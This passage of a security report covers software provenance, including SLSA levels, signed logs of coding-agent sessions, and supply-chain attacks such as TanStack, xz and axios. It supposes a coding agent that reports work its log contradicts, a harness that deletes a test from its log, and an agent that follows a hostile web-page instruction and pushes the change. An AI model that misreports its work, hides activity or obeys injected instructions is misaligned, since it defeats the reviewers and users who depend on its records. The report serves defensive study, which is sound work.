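Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case in which the logs worked but the monitoring failed. Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up internet addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake while testing its system. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

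Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice. It operates certificate logs and sells its customers alerts about certificates for their domains. It gives three reasons for its failure:

- Its alerts did not work for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- It had not built enough filtering to separate suspicious certificates from the very large number it issues legitimately, and its staff could not keep up by hand.
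- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports that outsiders sent through its vulnerability programme. They acted on a third, responding 34 minutes after somebody posted it to a public mailing list on 3 September. Three of the twelve certificates had not been revoked by then.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a private key, users whose devices trusted Fina, and a way to intercept their traffic. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities included Fina, but the lists of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

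The case supports transparency logs to some extent, since the certificates might never have been discovered without them. But Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up addresses do not require certificates to be logged. The certificates would have worked for those programs even if Fina had not logged them.

A log of software signatures has the same weakness. If someone signed a package with the orders service's identity, the entry would be public, but the team would find out only by watching for signatures it did not expect. Those would probably be harder to spot if agents released software many times a day. SLSA recommends that verifiers require an attestation to appear in a *monitored* log, and for most projects the monitoring is likely to be the harder part.

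### SLSA's levels

SLSA defines levels for grading how well others produce and protect provenance, but it does not provide a signing service or a log. The levels are divided into two tracks. The Build track covers the step from source to package, and the Source track, new in version 1.2, covers how changes enter the source. Level 0 in either track means no guarantee, and each higher level includes the requirements of those below it.

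| Level | Main requirement | Whom a user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned or incomplete | Everyone who handles the package or its provenance |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | The platform and, to a large extent, the people who run builds on it |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | The platform, including its administrators |
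| Source 1 | A version control system stores the code | Everyone who can change the repository, and the hosting platform |
| Source 2 | The platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each revision | The platform, and everyone allowed to make changes |
| Source 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches | The platform, and whoever sets the rules |
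| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | The platform, and the two people's honesty and care |

SLSA's *Build* track summary describes Level 1 provenance as "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 1 is meant to catch mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository. Level 2 protects the package and its provenance after the build. The platform must have some control that stops users from tampering with the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control. Level 2 is meant to deter people who would face legal or financial consequences, such as employees who could lose their jobs.

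Level 3 gives a much stronger guarantee. Build steps cannot access the signing key, one build cannot affect another, and the provenance must list every external parameter. But dependencies need only be listed on a best-effort basis, and the platform's administrators could still tamper with a build. According to SLSA, Level 3 ensures only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. It does not stop a producer from running a risky build, and malicious packages can carry valid provenance, as they did in the attack on the TanStack JavaScript libraries.

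In the Source track, the repository's owner alone defines the expected process, so a revision at Source Level 3 has followed whatever rules the organisation set. If the organisation claims that every revision on its main branch passed its tests, the platform must enforce that continuously, and any lapse restarts the period the claim covers.

SLSA comes closest to addressing correctness in its threat analysis, which includes an engineer who violates the organisation's policy by submitting a feature with a critical flaw in code that no test reaches. The remedy is for the platform to require tests that cover at least 95% of the code. The rate limiter could easily meet that requirement and still be wrong, because one test runs all the new lines and the mistake is in how many copies of the code the shop runs.

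SLSA also defines source integrity partly in terms of whether a revision represents the producer's intent. Read literally, that would cover the rate limiter, because the shop intended a limit of 100 requests a minute for the whole service. The requirements, however, concern only how a change is proposed, approved and recorded. The specification explicitly does not address several threats and properties:

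- whether developers followed secure coding practices;
- a producer who sets out to harm users;
- two trusted people who collude;
- a reviewer who is tricked by harmful code that looks harmless;
- a reviewer who approves changes without reading them;
- flaws in the source control software itself;
- packages whose names resemble those of popular ones;
- unsafe use of sound software.

A package's SLSA level also doesn't cover its dependencies. A user can check those separately, and then their dependencies, but has to stop somewhere. SLSA gives the example of the compiler's compiler's compiler, which is the problem Thompson described. SLSA's *current activities* page describes two draft tracks that would extend the checks to the build environment and to how organisations take in dependencies. The dependency track would record whichever checks an organisation applies, without prescribing particular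 scans.

### Reviewers and automated contributors

SLSA's *Source* requirements define a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so a coding agent cannot be one of the two trusted people who must agree to a change at Source Level 4. The number of people who must review the agent's work depends on whose account uploads it. If the developer uploads the change, the developer counts as one trusted person and a single reviewer can be the other. If the agent uploads it from its own account, two people must review and approve it. In the first case the developer may never have read the code, so a change can get less scrutiny when the agent's part in it is less visible.

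SLSA requires reviewers to approve the final version of the change, and the platform to show them clearly what the change would alter. It recommends, but does not require, that reviewers cover security-relevant properties of the code. They do not have to compare the change with the ticket or open files it does not modify, such as the deployment file.

SLSA also defines a "trusted robot", a program that the organisation has authorised to act in defined contexts and whose identity and codebase nobody can influence unilaterally. An organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from rules, including the one requiring two-party review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories.

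It is unclear whether a coding agent could qualify for an exemption from two-person review. An organisation could prevent any one person from controlling the harness's code and account, which would seem to satisfy SLSA's definition. But the definition doesn't mention prompts, and a single developer can still determine what the agent writes by writing the ticket. The author of a web page that the agent reads might be able to do the same. SLSA's threat analysis suggests that agents should not be exempt, because it recommends that two people review robots' changes too, in case a robot account is compromised. An organisation could therefore cite the definition to exempt its agents while ignoring this advice.

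The Build track's vocabulary fits agents even less well, because it defines source as something that people directly authored or reviewed. An agent's commit that no person has reviewed would therefore not count as source. Build provenance goes back only as far as the source. Source provenance covers how a revision entered the repository, and SLSA leaves its format to the hosting platform. Neither track requires a record of the agent's session, including its prompts, tool calls and abandoned test runs.

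### Guarantees and assumptions

The last column of the table refers to the five questions about the rate limiter, from who produced the change to whether the code is correct.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | Main assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto layout and links | Permitted parties signed for each listed step, and files did not change between steps | Keys are safe, machines are uncompromised and signers are honest | Completeness beyond the listed steps; truth of reported test results; correctness |
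| Signed in-toto statement | The holder of a key made a particular claim about an exact artifact, and nobody has altered it | Only the named signer can use the key | Completeness; truth; correctness |
| Sigstore signature | A particular account or build job signed the content at about a given time | Nobody else can obtain its identity token, and Sigstore's services and the identity provider work properly | Completeness; truth; correctness |
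| Transparency log | An entry is in the log, and the log has only grown | People monitor the log and compare its roots | Who produced the change, unless a signature shows it; events nobody submitted; truth; correctness |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | Which platform built the package, and from which source and parameters | The platform and its administrators are trustworthy, and the verifier checks the expected values | Who wrote the source; completeness of the dependency list; truth of the agent's work report; correctness |
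| SLSA Source Level 4 | Two trusted people's accounts approved the final revision under the organisation's rules | The hosting platform is trustworthy, and different people control the accounts | What happened in the agent's session; truth of the work report; correctness |

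## Signed records of agent sessions

SLSA's provenance begins with a commit and its entry into the repository, so it leaves out the agent session that came before. Several groups have designed signed records to cover such sessions. The closest fit for code is Agentic Process Evidence, a format that Kainan and Hershman published in October 2026.

### Agentic Process Evidence

The design has three parts: a collector that runs beside the harness and records events, a registry that stores the records, and a gate that checks them before a change moves on.

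The collector writes one log per session. Each log must identify the session and the harness and contain at least one timestamped event. Typical events are a prompt, a passage of the model's reasoning, a tool call with its arguments, the tool's result and the agent's reply. When a tool writes a file, the log can include the file's digest. Separate fields record the model that the harness requested and the model that actually ran, but both are optional, so a log can be valid without identifying any model.

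The collector can subscribe to events that the harness emits, read the harness's transcript, or act as a proxy between the harness and its model and tools. Only the proxy does not rely on the harness to report its own activity. All three methods miss any activity that does not reach the collector.

Once the commit exists, the collector uploads the logs and signs an in-toto statement. The statement's subject is the commit, and its body cites each log by address and SHA-256 digest. The body must also record the harness, an accountable owner, the start and end times, and the result. It may list the tools, the ticket, the guidelines the agent received and the people who reviewed the work. In Kainan and Hershman's example of a developer working alongside an agent, the owner and the only reviewer are the same person. This would satisfy a policy that merely requires a human reviewer, but not SLSA's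 highest source level.

The gate then works through these steps:

1. It fetches the statement for the commit and blocks the change if there is none.
2. It checks the signature against a list of authorised signers and checks the statement's type.
3. It compares the statement's subject with the commit identifier, which it must obtain independently.
4. It fetches every cited log and checks the digest.
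5. It applies the organisation's policies. For those written in ordinary language, an evaluator (often another language model) reads the logs and signs its own verdict.

Small configuration details can let changes pass the gate without evidence. GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so the gate has to report a failure when evidence is missing.

In Kainan and Hershman's worked example, which is also a rate limiter, the agent writes a file called rate_limit.py and then reports that it has added rate limiting. However, the digest that the log gives for the finished file is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. This is presumably a placeholder, since the examples illustrate the format and do not come from a deployment. If the file really were empty, the log would contradict the agent's report, but the signature and digest checks would still pass.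 To catch the problem, someone would have to write a policy that looks for empty files.

A signature can't show that a log is complete or true, so Kainan and Hershman place their trust in the collector. They therefore want the log store and the signing key kept out of reach of any tool the agent can call. The policy engine and its rules need the same protection. Kainan and Hershman report no results from running the system, so their paper offers no evidence about how complete the logs would be or how often the language-based policies would produce the right verdict.

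Blocking commits without a statement doesn't detect a missing session. If two sessions worked on the rate limiter and the collector captured only one, the statement, the signature and the log's digest would all still pass verification.

### What one working system captured

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports tests of software that records an agent's run, signs and timestamps the record, and enters it in a Merkle log. In ten scenarios, the software captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. However, the records were only about 65% complete when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, because the software does not yet capture some categories of event.

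Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried, though three kinds and ten scenarios are a small sample. Whoever holds the signing key can also sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

The software can also replay a recorded run using the model's stored replies, although only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. Replay could help an investigator reconstruct what the agent did, but it would not expose the fault in the rate limiter, because a faithful replay would start one server process, as the agent did.

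Publishing digests more widely doesn't show that the records are true either. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, stores the digest of each prompt and code change on a public blockchain, at a modelled cost of 0.18 to 0.35 US cents per entry. This shows that each record existed by a certain time, what order the entries came in and which key submitted them. As Santos acknowledges, the operator could still invent a prompt before submitting it. For timestamps alone, Santos recommends cheaper and more mature services, such as Sigstore's log.

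### Tying a record to a commit

Programmers routinely amend commits or rebase them (replay them on top of newer code), either of which produces a new commit identifier. Kainan and Hershman would therefore make the statement only when the commit exists on the organisation's main branch. That suits a gate at deployment, but a gate at merge runs before the commit reaches the main branch. It would have to check a statement about the commit on the branch being merged, which the merge may replace with a new commit. A second statement could link the two commits.

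*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that an attacker without the signing key can make a second version of a signed commit with the same files and metadata, a valid signature and a "Verified" badge on GitHub, but a different identifier. The attacker re-encodes the signature, which changes the identifier because the identifier is computed partly from the signature. This doesn't break the hash function, since it doesn't require finding two contents with the same identifier.

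A gate that requires a statement for each exact identifier would block the copy, which is the safe outcome. If the shop instead used a list of banned commits and added the faulty rate limiter by its identifier, the copy would get through with the same fault.

### Attribution by line and by account

Other designs connect different things and depend on different record keepers.

| Design | What it ties together | Who writes the record | Who holds the signing key |
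|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Process Evidence | Session logs and a commit | A collector attached to the harness | The organisation that runs the collector |
| Line-level attribution | Lines of code and the agent, model and conversation behind them | The agent's own tooling | Nobody, by default |
| Push attribution | A commit and the account that pushed it | The hosting platform | No separate key; readers rely on the platform |
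| Receiver-signed receipts | A call to a service and its result | The service that received the call | That service |
| Hardware attestation | A computing environment and the software loaded into it | The processor | The processor, with a certificate from its manufacturer |

Line-level attribution extends "git blame", the command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. According to Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), that command can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI code editor, defines a common format for recording this. According to Morph's *Agent Trace*, each record marks ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown and links them to a model and a conversation. It also contains a digest of the lines, so that software can follow them when they move to another file. The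 digest uses Murmur3, a fast hash function not designed to resist forgery, so it doesn't help detect tampering.

Git AI, a free extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, collects this kind of information. After an agent edits a file or runs a shell command, a hook compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. Git AI counts lines that change between agent runs as human-written. When someone commits, it gathers the marks into a log and attaches the log to the commit as a Git note. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* says that the agents themselves report which lines they wrote, and that the extension never tries to detect AI code from its style.

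Line-level attribution recorded by the agents themselves avoids the errors of guesswork, but it misses code from any tool that doesn't record its work. A developer who pastes code from a chatbot in a browser would be listed as its author. Git also stores notes separately from commits, so anyone with write access to the repository can change the attribution in a note without changing the commit's identifier. Line-level attribution is therefore more useful to a team that wants to understand its own code than to an auditor who doesn't trust the team.

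Push attribution comes from a party outside the harness. GitHub warns in *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (12 October 2026) that an attacker with a minor account can fill in a commit's author and committer fields to make it seem to come from a trusted maintainer. GitHub already authenticated each push, and it now permanently keeps the pushing account's identity with every commit. An organisation can also block pushes whose committer address doesn't belong to the pushing account. The preview is limited to enterprise customers, and the new rule covers only the committer field, so the author field can still name somebody else.

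GitHub's record of a push is independent of the agent, because the agent can't edit it. But the record identifies an account, and many agents don't have one of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If the rate limiter's agent pushes with the developer's credentials, GitHub will correctly record the developer's account, but the record won't show that an agent used it. An organisation that follows SLSA's review rules would then need only one additional reviewer.

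### Receipts from the receiving service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) addresses the problem that the party whose conduct is in question usually writes the log. In several of the designs Figuera compares, the agent, its platform or a proxy controlled by the agent's operator signs the record. In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's call signs it instead.

When an agent calls a service, it presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key. After handling the call, the service writes a receipt with the type of action, the digests of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log. The owner finds the receipts by searching for the token's digest.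 Someone who controls both the agent and its operator's machines can't forge a receipt without a service's signing key.

Figuera names three weaknesses: an agent that calls no services leaves no receipts, a service could collude with the operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The first is serious for code because editing a file and running a test on the same machine involve no outside service. Most of the work on the rate limiter would therefore produce no receipts.

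The model's provider might be the most useful service to issue receipts, because an agent's tool calls begin as text that the model returns. Suppose the harness deleted from its log the test that the agent ran with four server processes. The provider's receipts would include one for the exchange in which the model requested the test, and the harness would have no logged text to match it. The owner would learn that something was missing, though not necessarily what. This works only if somebody else hosts the model.

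### What hardware attestation measures

A signed session log may include a model's name, but that name is only what the harness reported. A provider's signed statement of which model it served would be stronger evidence, if the provider is honest. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes a company that lies about which model it has deployed among the possible adversaries. Hardware attestation is meant to reduce the need to trust such a company's word.

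Some server processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to read or change. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it to produce a digest called the measurement. On request, the processor signs a report containing the measurement, details of its firmware and a value that the software supplies, such as a nonce from the verifier. The verifier checks the signature, follows a certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the measurement with the digest of the software it expected.

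The measurement covers what the processor loaded at the start. If the software loads the model's weights afterwards, it has to hash them itself and put that digest in the report. The measurement doesn't include prompts and web pages that arrive later. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about workload identities, short-lived credentials a system issues after checking a running program. These authenticate the container but don't guarantee what the program inside will do next.

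Coding agents also tend to run in two places, with the model on a provider's servers and the harness on a developer's laptop or a build machine, so attesting the model's server wouldn't verify the harness, which writes the log. TRACE, a draft format that Kainan and Hershman review, covers more of the run by combining the model's identity, a measurement of the software and a digest of the tool transcript. It doesn't tie any of these to the resulting commit.

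Attacks published in 2025 weakened the guarantee that hardware attestation provides. That October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption is deterministic, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, and these patterns let the researchers recover Intel attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report with any measurement, including one for software that isn't running in a protected environment. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation of work on its graphics processors. Two other attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke similar protections on machines with an older type of memory.

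All three attacks require physical access, which Intel and AMD treat as outside the scope of these protections. Neither a coding agent nor a remote intruder can install a circuit board, so attestation can still show the shop whether either has replaced the software on its servers. It is much weaker evidence that the machine's owner or host hasn't done so. A customer relying on a provider's attestation now also has to trust the physical security of the provider's data centre, even though attestation was supposed to reduce the need to trust the provider. Ansari found that none of the twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms in the study was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself.

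### The rate limiter under each design

Suppose the shop adopted all five designs and each worked as intended.

| Design | Who produced the change? | Is the record unaltered? | Is the record complete? | Are its claims true? | Is the code correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Process Evidence | Harness, owner and usually the model | Yes, since signing | Only if every session reached the collector | Not shown | Not shown |
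| Line-level attribution | Agent and model for each line | Not shown without a signature | Only for agents that report their edits | Not shown | Not shown |
| Push attribution | The account that pushed | Depends on GitHub | For pushes to GitHub | Only that this account pushed | Not shown |
| Receiver-signed receipts | The token that the agent used | Yes, once in the log | Only for calls to participating services | Only that the service reported a call and its result | Not shown |
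| Hardware attestation | The software that the processor loaded | Yes, if the chip's key is safe | Not shown | Only which software was loaded | Not shown |

The service would still admit 400 requests a minute. Combining the designs makes it much harder to misrepresent who did the work, but nobody misrepresented anything in this case.

A session log could still have helped catch the fault. Kainan and Hershman want a gate to check, among other things, whether the agent saw the context it needed. The shop could require any agent that changes a service-wide limit to read the deployment file first. The rate limiter's log has no record of the agent opening that file, so under that rule the gate would have stopped the change and sent it to a person. The missing record is evidence about the code that neither the diff nor the passing test provides.

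The policy would work only if someone at the shop already knew that the number of server processes matters for such limits. A team that knew this could also check the limit directly with a test that starts four processes. And an agent might open the deployment file, pass the gate and still keep a separate counter in each process.

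## Attacks that carried valid provenance

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious files to npm under the names of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Every file had a valid attestation. TanStack's own release pipeline signed the files, so the attacker did not need to forge a signature or steal an npm password.

### The TanStack packages

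TanStack builds and publishes its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on GitHub's machines. A file called a workflow lists the steps of each job. With trusted publishing, npm accepts uploads from a workflow that the project has registered. The job authenticates with a short-lived token like the one Sigstore uses, instead of a stored password.

SLSA's own account of the attack describes three weaknesses that the attacker used in turn:

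1. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from proposed changes with the project's own privileges, even when the proposal came from a stranger. The attacker proposed a change that contained malicious code.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that the project's jobs share.
3. When the release job later restored those files, the attacker's code ran inside it, copied the job's identity token from memory and used the token to publish to npm.

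The attacker planted the malicious code about eight hours before the release, according to TanStack's report, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. Before the release, the attacker emptied the proposed change and closed it. A maintainer then started the release job by merging an unrelated change from another contributor. The malicious code was in neither that change nor the main branch, so a reviewer who read every line of both would not have found it.

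The malware also stole credentials from the machines that installed it and republished other packages its victims maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath, in an attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud.

One record in this case was false. The malicious commit's author line contained the name "claude" and an invented GitHub address, although Anthropic's model was not involved. A count of AI-written commits based on author lines would have wrongly included this one.

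The attestations accurately identified the builder as a GitHub-hosted machine, the repository as TanStack/router and the workflow as release.yml on the main branch. A user would normally infer that the packages were what release.yml produces from that source, but this was false. GitHub had skipped the workflow's publishing step, and the attacker's code had uploaded the packages from elsewhere in the same job.

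A user who compared the attestation with the expected builder, repository and workflow would therefore have accepted the package. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* records that the attacker did not modify the workflow file, so inspecting that file would not have helped either.

### Packages from failed runs

The attacker's code broke the project's tests, so GitHub skipped the publishing step. Both runs that produced malicious packages ended with the status "failure", but their packages still appeared on npm. In this workflow, a legitimate package could not come from a run whose tests had failed, so a published package from a failed run was very strong evidence that something was wrong. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have exposed the attack within minutes.

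Standard tools for verifying provenance do not check a run's status, and these runs had no final status when the packages were published. According to TanStack's timeline, the first packages reached npm at 19:20:39 UTC, eight seconds before the run ended. In the second run, the gap was six seconds. The attestations had to exist before the runs finished, so they could not have included the outcome. To take the outcome into account, somebody would have had to compare npm's records with GitHub's afterwards, or npm would have had to hold the packages until the run ended.

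An outside researcher reported the attack on TanStack within about half an hour. TanStack acknowledged that it had no alerts of its own for unexpected releases. It could not remove most of the affected packages itself, because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that others depend on.

TanStack also says it was lucky that the attack broke the tests. A more careful attacker could have left them passing and published unnoticed for hours longer. An alarm for packages published from failed runs is worthwhile, but it would miss malicious packages from successful runs. It would probably also raise some false alarms in other projects, since a job can publish properly and then fail at a later step.

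### Level 2 or Level 3?

Several security companies reported that the packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. SANS Internet Storm Center, citing Wiz, StepSecurity and Snyk, called this the first documented npm attack of its kind and concluded that provenance no longer rules out a malicious package.

SLSA agrees that the signatures were valid but disputes the level, because it rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. The attack poisoned another build's cache, reached the platform's secrets and influenced the environment of a later build, all of which Level 3 forbids. SLSA argues that the attacker could not have poisoned the cache on a platform that met Level 3.

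SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification, but it seems to be right that TanStack's builds did not meet Level 3, because they were not isolated from one another. The confusion is understandable because GitHub Actions can produce both provenance that meets Level 3 and provenance that does not. It can reach Level 3 if developers hand the build to a shared workflow that they do not control. Users cannot tell from a valid signature alone which level applies. They have to know what the particular builder guarantees, and few are likely to have checked.

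GitHub has since closed part of the route for all projects. Since June, jobs that outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's shared cache but not write to it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). GitHub also changed a standard component so that workflows no longer fetch outsiders' code under the commonly exploited triggers unless a project opts in, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026). Neither change protects the token once hostile code is running in the release job, and a malicious dependency could also bring such code in. npm's staged publishing, which is optional, addresses that problem by holding each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A stolen token would then not be enough to release a version, and a maintainer would probably have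 questioned 84 unexpected files before approving them.

According to SLSA, even Level 3 does not verify the intent behind the source or the build configuration, and once hostile code runs inside a trusted build, no policy applied to the resulting attestation can remedy the compromise. The misconfigured workflow that let the attacker in is outside SLSA's scope.

### Authorised builds of unauthorised code

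An attack in September 2026 shows why isolation isn't enough. The attacker had taken over the account of a maintainer of dforge-mcp, a small npm package, and could push changes directly to its main branch. The attacker changed the release workflow to run on any push, added a line of malicious code, and let the pipeline publish the package (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*). The malicious version was the latest on npm for nearly 36 minutes.

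This build broke no isolation rule. GitHub built the commit it received, npm accepted the package from the registered workflow, and the attestation correctly identified the attacker's commit. A Level 3 attestation would have identified the same commit. CloudSEK, a security company that investigated the attack, wrote that provenance attests "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest".

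The attestation was still useful to investigators because it identified the exact commit, and it remains in Sigstore's public log. Requiring a second person to approve every change, as SLSA's highest source level does, might have stopped the attack. CloudSEK recommends a less demanding measure, an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In this attack, that change came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended.

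CloudSEK also points out that anyone who can push to such a repository can publish packages from it. Coding agents often have permission to push. If an agent follows a hostile instruction on a web page and pushes the resulting change to a branch that publishes automatically, users will receive a correctly attested package that contains the change.

Other attacks in the same months took similar routes:

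- On 1 June malware compromised 32 of Red Hat's npm packages through a hijacked pipeline that produced valid attestations, according to Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026). Red Hat said that none of its official products were affected.
- In July attackers stole an automation account's token from AsyncAPI, an open-source project, and pushed their own commits to branches that publish automatically. Microsoft (2026) found that the project's legitimate workflows then gave the poisoned packages valid provenance.
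- On 28 August an attacker published ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports.

### SolarWinds, xz and Ultralytics

Attackers exploited genuine release channels before npm had attestations. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, they had broken into the server that built Orion, the company's network-monitoring product. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, published the following month, the malware waited for a build of Orion to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as an ordinary update. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. Because the source repository was genuine, provenance from that server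 would have identified the right source even though the build contained a backdoor. Level 3 would not necessarily have helped, because the attackers controlled the build platform itself.

A maintainer of xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, put a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why remote logins were using too much processor time, and reported it to a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for more than two years and had authority to release it. The hostile code was disguised as test data in the repository, and a script that appeared only in the release archives activated it during the build. The build system was not compromised, and the maintainer's account and signature were genuine, but the maintainer was malicious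 and the archives did not match the repository. Provenance from a hosted build might have exposed the mismatch, but a maintainer with Jia Tan's authority could have avoided it by committing the script to the repository.

The attack on Ultralytics, which makes a popular image-recognition library for Python, most resembled the one on TanStack. In December 2024 an attacker exploited a workflow that handled outsiders' proposed changes and poisoned the project's build cache. According to the analysis by the Python Package Index (PyPI), Python's main package registry, the project's real workflow then used the poisoned cache to publish two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The repository and publishing identity were also genuine. A few days later the attacker bypassed the workflow and published two more versions with a stolen upload token. These had no attestations, unlike the first two,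 so investigators could work out how each pair had reached the registry.

### When provenance is missing

The compromise of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests, is the best-known recent case in which missing provenance pointed to an attack. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares npm's records for 1.14.1 with those for 1.14.0, the legitimate version before it. GitHub Actions had published 1.14.0 through trusted publishing, but 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's account and its record lacked the field that identifies a trusted publisher.

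The missing provenance was visible as soon as 1.14.1 appeared, but it does not seem to have led to the attack's discovery. VentureBeat reports that the first infections came 89 seconds after the release and that a malware scanner flagged it after six minutes. npm had no rule to reject a package without provenance from a project that normally supplied it. The malicious versions stayed available for about three hours, during which the attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to delete two public warnings.

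The other malicious version, 0.30.4, would have been harder to spot this way. The axios team had set up trusted publishing for its 1.x versions but still used a long-lived token for the older 0.x line, so 0.x releases normally lacked provenance.

Since November 2025 pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has offered a rule that could have blocked 1.14.1. The rule refuses any version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 reconstructed attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17 of the releases, but the attackers already had enough access to add evidence that would have got 15 of those 17 past it. The rule ranks the kind of evidence a release carries and does not check whether the identity in that evidence is the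 usual one.

Checking the identity as well produces many alarms. Santos-Grueiro tried a rule that alerts whenever the full signing identity changes, and it fired for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signed releases. The main cause was a harmless change in the branch or tag name, which is included in the certificate and often differs between releases.

Even the simpler rule blocks legitimate software. Of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install at their latest version. Fourteen of those failures came from a single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of semver, a library that many tools depend on. The rule blocked 7.6% of recently updated packages. An urgent fix that a maintainer publishes by hand can look the same in the registry's records as a release from an attacker who has the maintainer's password.

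The rule also needs earlier releases to compare with. In Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware advisories since April 2023, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier releases with such evidence, and two campaigns accounted for about half of those packages. Waiting one day before installing any new release would have done better on the reconstructed attacks, keeping out 36 of the 41 malicious releases without checking provenance. But waiting works only because somebody else finds the malware in the meantime.

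### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

Estimates of the share of packages with attestations differ by a factor of at least six, mostly because they count different packages. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of each package in four registries, including npm and PyPI. Between 2.0% and 6.6% had an attestation, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found attestations for 43% of packages sampled from npm and 40% of those sampled from PyPI. Those samples included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and a package counted if any one of its releases had an attestation.

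Both results can be right, because registries contain huge numbers of abandoned packages whose owners will never add attestations. Someone who installs popular, well-maintained packages will find attestations on far more than 6.6% of them, though neither study measured the share of downloads that have attestations.

Much less is known about how many users verify attestations. The closest figure is from Santos-Grueiro, who counted 4,516 public GitHub repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, that had switched on pnpm's rule. Of these, 994 had made an exception for the semver fix. The count leaves out private repositories and people who use other tools, so it is not an estimate of everyone who checks. pnpm's rule is also a rather weak check, because it does not compare the source repository with the expected one.

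Still, the rule is off by default in pnpm, and InfoQ describes trusted and staged publishing as optional and unevenly adopted. Most people probably never verify where the packages they install came from. If so, most attestations currently help people investigate attacks but do little to prevent them.

### What incident reports can't show

These incident reports are poor evidence that provenance does not work, because they describe attacks that succeeded at least briefly. If attackers tried to plant 100 malicious releases and provenance checks stopped 90, the public record might contain only the other ten, all with valid provenance. The record would look the same if attackers had tried to plant only ten and the checks had stopped none.

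Provenance and trusted publishing may have prevented some attacks. SLSA considers Level 2 effective against impostor packages, at least for users who check the source repository. Trusted publishing also removes the long-lived tokens that thieves look for, whether or not anyone reads the attestations, and thefts prevented this way don't appear in incident reports. The rise in attacks on pipelines in 2026 could mean that stealing passwords has become less rewarding, or only that attackers learned a new technique from one another.

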